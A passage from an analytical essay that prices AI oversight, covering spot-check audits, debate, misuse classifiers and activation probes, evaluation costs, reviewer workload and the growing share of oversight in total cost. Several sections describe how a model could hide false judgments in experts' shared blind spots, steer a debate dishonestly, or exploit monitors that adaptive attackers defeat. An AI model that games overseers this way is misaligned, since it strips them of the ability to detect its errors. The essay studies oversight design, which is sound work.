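The overseer could hold a debate about every answer for $250 million, 0.25% of the price of a full review. This requires that one of the two models is truthful and can find the other's mistakes.

An overseer who cares only about the overall failure rate can also spend less on spot checks. Checking one random judgment in each of 300,000 answers gives the same 95% confidence as checking 300 in each of 3,150. Those checks would cost only $3 million, but the model would also have to write 300,000 records, which would cost $30 million. At $100 per record, the cheapest plan is to check about 42 judgments in each of 8,700 answers, for a total of $4.5 million. The overseer would miss about two-thirds of the wrong answers in that sample, but it would contain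 more of them than the sample of 3,150.

### Which assumption changes the total most

The $9.8 million total for sampling and spot checks depends on a tolerable failure rate of 0.1%, robustness of 1% and experts who are always right. Changing one of these at a time gives very different totals:

| Change | Answers audited | Judgments per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,150 | 300 | $9.8 million |
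| Each expert errs at random on 1% of judgments | 3,150 | About 312 | $10.1 million |
| All experts share a blind spot covering 0.5% of judgments | 3,150 | 600 | $19 million |
| Robustness is 0.01% | 3,150 | 9,500 | $300 million |
| The tolerable failure rate is one in a million | 3.15 million | 300 | $9.8 billion |
| All experts share a blind spot covering more than 1% of judgments | Any number | Any number | No guarantee |

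Random errors add little to the cost of oversight because the overseer can repeat the check. If lawyers err on 1% of 945,000 checks, about 9,450 of the model's correct predictions will look false. The overseer can have four more lawyers check each of these and count it as false only if at least three of them also disagree with the model. This costs about $380,000 and leaves less than a 4% chance that any correct prediction is counted as false.

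A shared blind spot is much worse. If every lawyer wrongly approves the same 2% of clauses, a model that can predict which ones can put all its false judgments there, and asking more lawyers won't expose them. If the blind spot covers only 0.5% of clauses, the model has to falsify at least another 0.5% elsewhere, so the overseer can still catch it with twice as many checks.

With robustness of 0.01%, one or two false judgments can decide the outcome, so spot checks save little or nothing.

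Lowering the tolerable rate to one in a million multiplies the total by 1,000 because the overseer needs 1,000 times as many audits. If the overseer cares only about these million answers, running 300 checks on each costs $3.1 billion and gives a 95% chance of finding a single wrong answer among them.

These changes affect debate differently. A debate that searches by halving doesn't need robustness, so it costs the same when a single judgment can decide the outcome. At one in a million, 3 million debates would cost $750 million. But even a small blind spot shared by all the lawyers can make a debate fail, because a dishonest debater can steer it to a step they misjudge.

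### What monitoring costs

Companies have published cost figures for one kind of oversight, screening all traffic for misuse. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers, separate language models that look for dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated their cost from the number of tokens each would process, based on 1,000 real exchanges. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that collects such figures, reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and cut the success rate of attempts to bypass its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's estimate for a later system was about 1% of compute.

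Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a monitor as capable as the model can double the total cost. They studied a cheaper monitor called a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal values that the model computes anyway. Their best probes recognized requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

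*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives formulas for this difference. For a text of L tokens and a model with H activations per token, one common kind of probe takes about 4LH + 5L operations, while a separate monitor with P parameters takes about 2PL. If H is 5,000 and P is 7 billion, the probe takes about 700,000 times fewer operations. Memory use differs less. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small Llama model with a probe used at most 7.0 gigabytes, while adding a separate guard model raised the total to between 8.0 and 22.8 gigabytes.

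Probes take this little compute only if they read the activations of the model that wrote the text. An overseer who has to feed the text through another model to get activations also needs the compute for a full run of that model.

Combining a probe with a language model can give better results than either alone. In the system that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe selected which exchanges a small classifier would examine. This cut computation by a factor of 100 and made the system harder to fool than the classifier alone.

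These savings have limits. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapted to the monitor. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for misaligned behavior and says this takes significant compute. Screening for misuse is also a narrow task, and none of these monitors replaces a lawyer's judgment about a contract.

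### What evaluations and model judges cost

Evaluating an AI agent costs more than asking a chatbot a question, because the agent may take hundreds of steps on each task. The price of one evaluation varies greatly:

- *EEGAgentBench* (2026) estimates between $15 and $2,397 per model for 1,072 tasks in analyzing brain recordings. The most expensive model was not among the best.
- *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 for one pass of one model over a software benchmark. Developers repeat such tests after each change, so a development cycle may involve dozens of them.
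- *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* spent $13,993 on Gemini 2.5 Flash across six benchmarks in a setting where the model made several attempts at each task.
- ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports $26,000 for a test on unfamiliar game-like environments. With software that let the model keep its earlier reasoning, the test cost $19,000 and the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

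Programs can score many of these tasks, so the money mostly goes to running the model. At $10 per judgment, $26,000 would cover about a quarter of the expert judgments behind one contract. High prices also mean fewer repeated runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) ran each model only once, following the practice of an earlier benchmark whose runs cost up to thousands of dollars per model.

When a program can't score the output, another model often does, which can cost more than producing the output. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), ten AI agents planned experiments on 200 simulated systems for about $50, or 2.5 cents per agent per system. Two model judges then scored 400 of the records on four criteria for about $40, or 10 cents per record.

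Model judges are still far cheaper than experts. At the running example's rate of $120 an hour, ten minutes of an expert's time costs $20, which would pay for a model to judge 200 such records.

### How good the cheap judgments are

A model that judges a clause for one cent would cut spending on spot checks from $9.5 million to $9,450. The savings are worth little if the model is often wrong, and models still do poorly on some judgments that matter for safety.

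*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

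The experts' agreement resulted from careful selection. It was 53% before the researchers discussed the proposals and 68% afterward, when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments made with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five helped raise it to 77%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and argued that both they and the models could do better with more effort.

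If graders disagreed on 23% of answers, the owner's help would also be useless to an auditor who can't tolerate an error of more than 46 percentage points.

Cheap judges can make up for low accuracy only if their errors are independent. If a judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 131 independent votes is right 99% of the time. At one cent per vote, this costs $1.31, still much less than $10. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two votes have a correlation of 0.1, averaging any number of votes gives no more precision than averaging ten independent ones.

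Results on other tasks are more favorable but vary. Bavaresco (2025) found that models are reliable judges for some language tasks and unreliable for others, depending on the property they judge and the expertise of the people they are compared with. An overseer who wants to use a model judge therefore has to compare it with experts on the specific task, which adds to F.

### Whether people can review enough

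The formula assumes that the overseer can always buy more judgments at the same price. At one software company, however, output grew faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each of them completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers there, found that the company did not reach this target until the tenth month.

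The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times what it was in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

If these figures share a baseline, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. In the formula's terms, the company let A grow more slowly than its output and reduced J.

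He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures cover a short period and miss many defects, and the company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes. The result suggests that many of the missing reviews would have found little, but it doesn't show what they would have found in rare, serious cases.

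Public code shows a similar pattern among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes written without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among contributors who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI doesn't explain the whole difference.

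### Why asymptotic bounds make poor budgets

The theorems show how the required resources grow, usually leaving out constant factors. Estimating a budget requires those factors, which can outweigh the savings. For instance, the debate protocol for random human answers needs about 20 million judgments.

Requiring more certainty can multiply the cost of oversight. The 300 spot checks in the priced example leave a 5% chance of missing a wrong answer. Guan and colleagues, in their experiment with handwritten digits, used enough checks to keep this chance below one in 2^41, or about one in 2 trillion. Meeting that standard at 1% robustness would take about 2,830 judgments and cost $28,300 per answer.

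Many bounds also leave out logarithmic factors. The protocol by Chen and colleagues for questions in d levels takes on the order of d/ε queries, multiplied by a security parameter and powers of logarithms. If the omitted factor were the square of the base-2 logarithm of a million, which is about 400, then with d = 1 and ε = 1% the protocol would need 40,000 judgments to check an answer that depends on 10,000.

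The method with the best bound may not be the one that people can use. In theory, the verifier's running time in Guan and colleagues' protocol hardly grows with the size of the computation. Their program arranges the data in a simpler way that makes part of the verifier's work grow with the square root of that size. The theorem's prover takes linear time, but it relies on an error-correcting code that they did not implement, and they call that version a theoretical result for now. Their verifier was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million judgments, though each judgment was just a table lookup.

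Set-up costs disappear from a bound when the overseer can spread them over many answers, but it can't always do so. If one written procedure covers every contract, 1,000 hours of expert work at $120 an hour add only $120,000. If each audited contract needs its own procedure and writing one takes ten hours, the 3,150 procedures cost $3.8 million and raise the total by about 40%.

The theorems also leave out the work of finding where lawyers are wrong, which an overseer has to do to get good contracts and not just contracts that lawyers would approve.

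### Whether oversight will stay a small share of total cost

Suppose producing each answer in the running example costs $100, the same as recording its 10,000 judgments. Producing a million answers then costs $100 million, and the $9.8 million audit is about 9% of the total cost. If the company produced 10 million answers of the same kind, the same audit would still rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, but it would be only about 1% of the total cost. When errors are repairable and the work is robust, oversight can therefore become a smaller share of the total cost as use grows.

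Better methods can also reduce the overhead of a check, as they did when Anthropic cut its screening overhead from 23.7% to about 1%. If the premises of debate hold, the $750,000 debate audit makes up less than 1% of the total cost even at a million answers.

But computation may get cheaper much faster than expert time. If running the model cost a tenth as much, the million answers would cost $10 million to produce and the judgments would still cost $9.5 million, so oversight would make up almost half the total. Longer or harder answers could raise oversight's share by requiring more judgments or better-paid experts.

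Stricter requirements raise oversight's share of the total cost further. If the tolerable failure rate is one in a million, that share is 99% at the original prices. Expanding the deployment doesn't lower the share if a single failure would be a catastrophe, because a larger deployment then needs a proportionally lower failure rate.

Judge error may also get worse as models improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to have AI agents do the research meant to make future AI systems safe. They argue that training agents to win human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents that share weights and training data may also repeat each other's errors, so a large body of research can contain much less independent evidence than it seems to. If so, collecting more judgments of the same kind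 won't fix the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues see two other approaches. Developers could train agents on tasks people can check and predict how well the training will carry over to tasks people can't check, or they could break hard tasks into easier ones. They note that existing methods for the second approach, including debate, lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

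This argument applies less to work where mistakes eventually come to light. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields, later research or the behavior of real systems exposes errors that reviewers missed. A badly drafted contract, for example, may lead to a dispute that the overseer can use to find a blind spot no lawyer had noticed. An overseer who can't tolerate even one failure has to find the blind spot before the system is in use.
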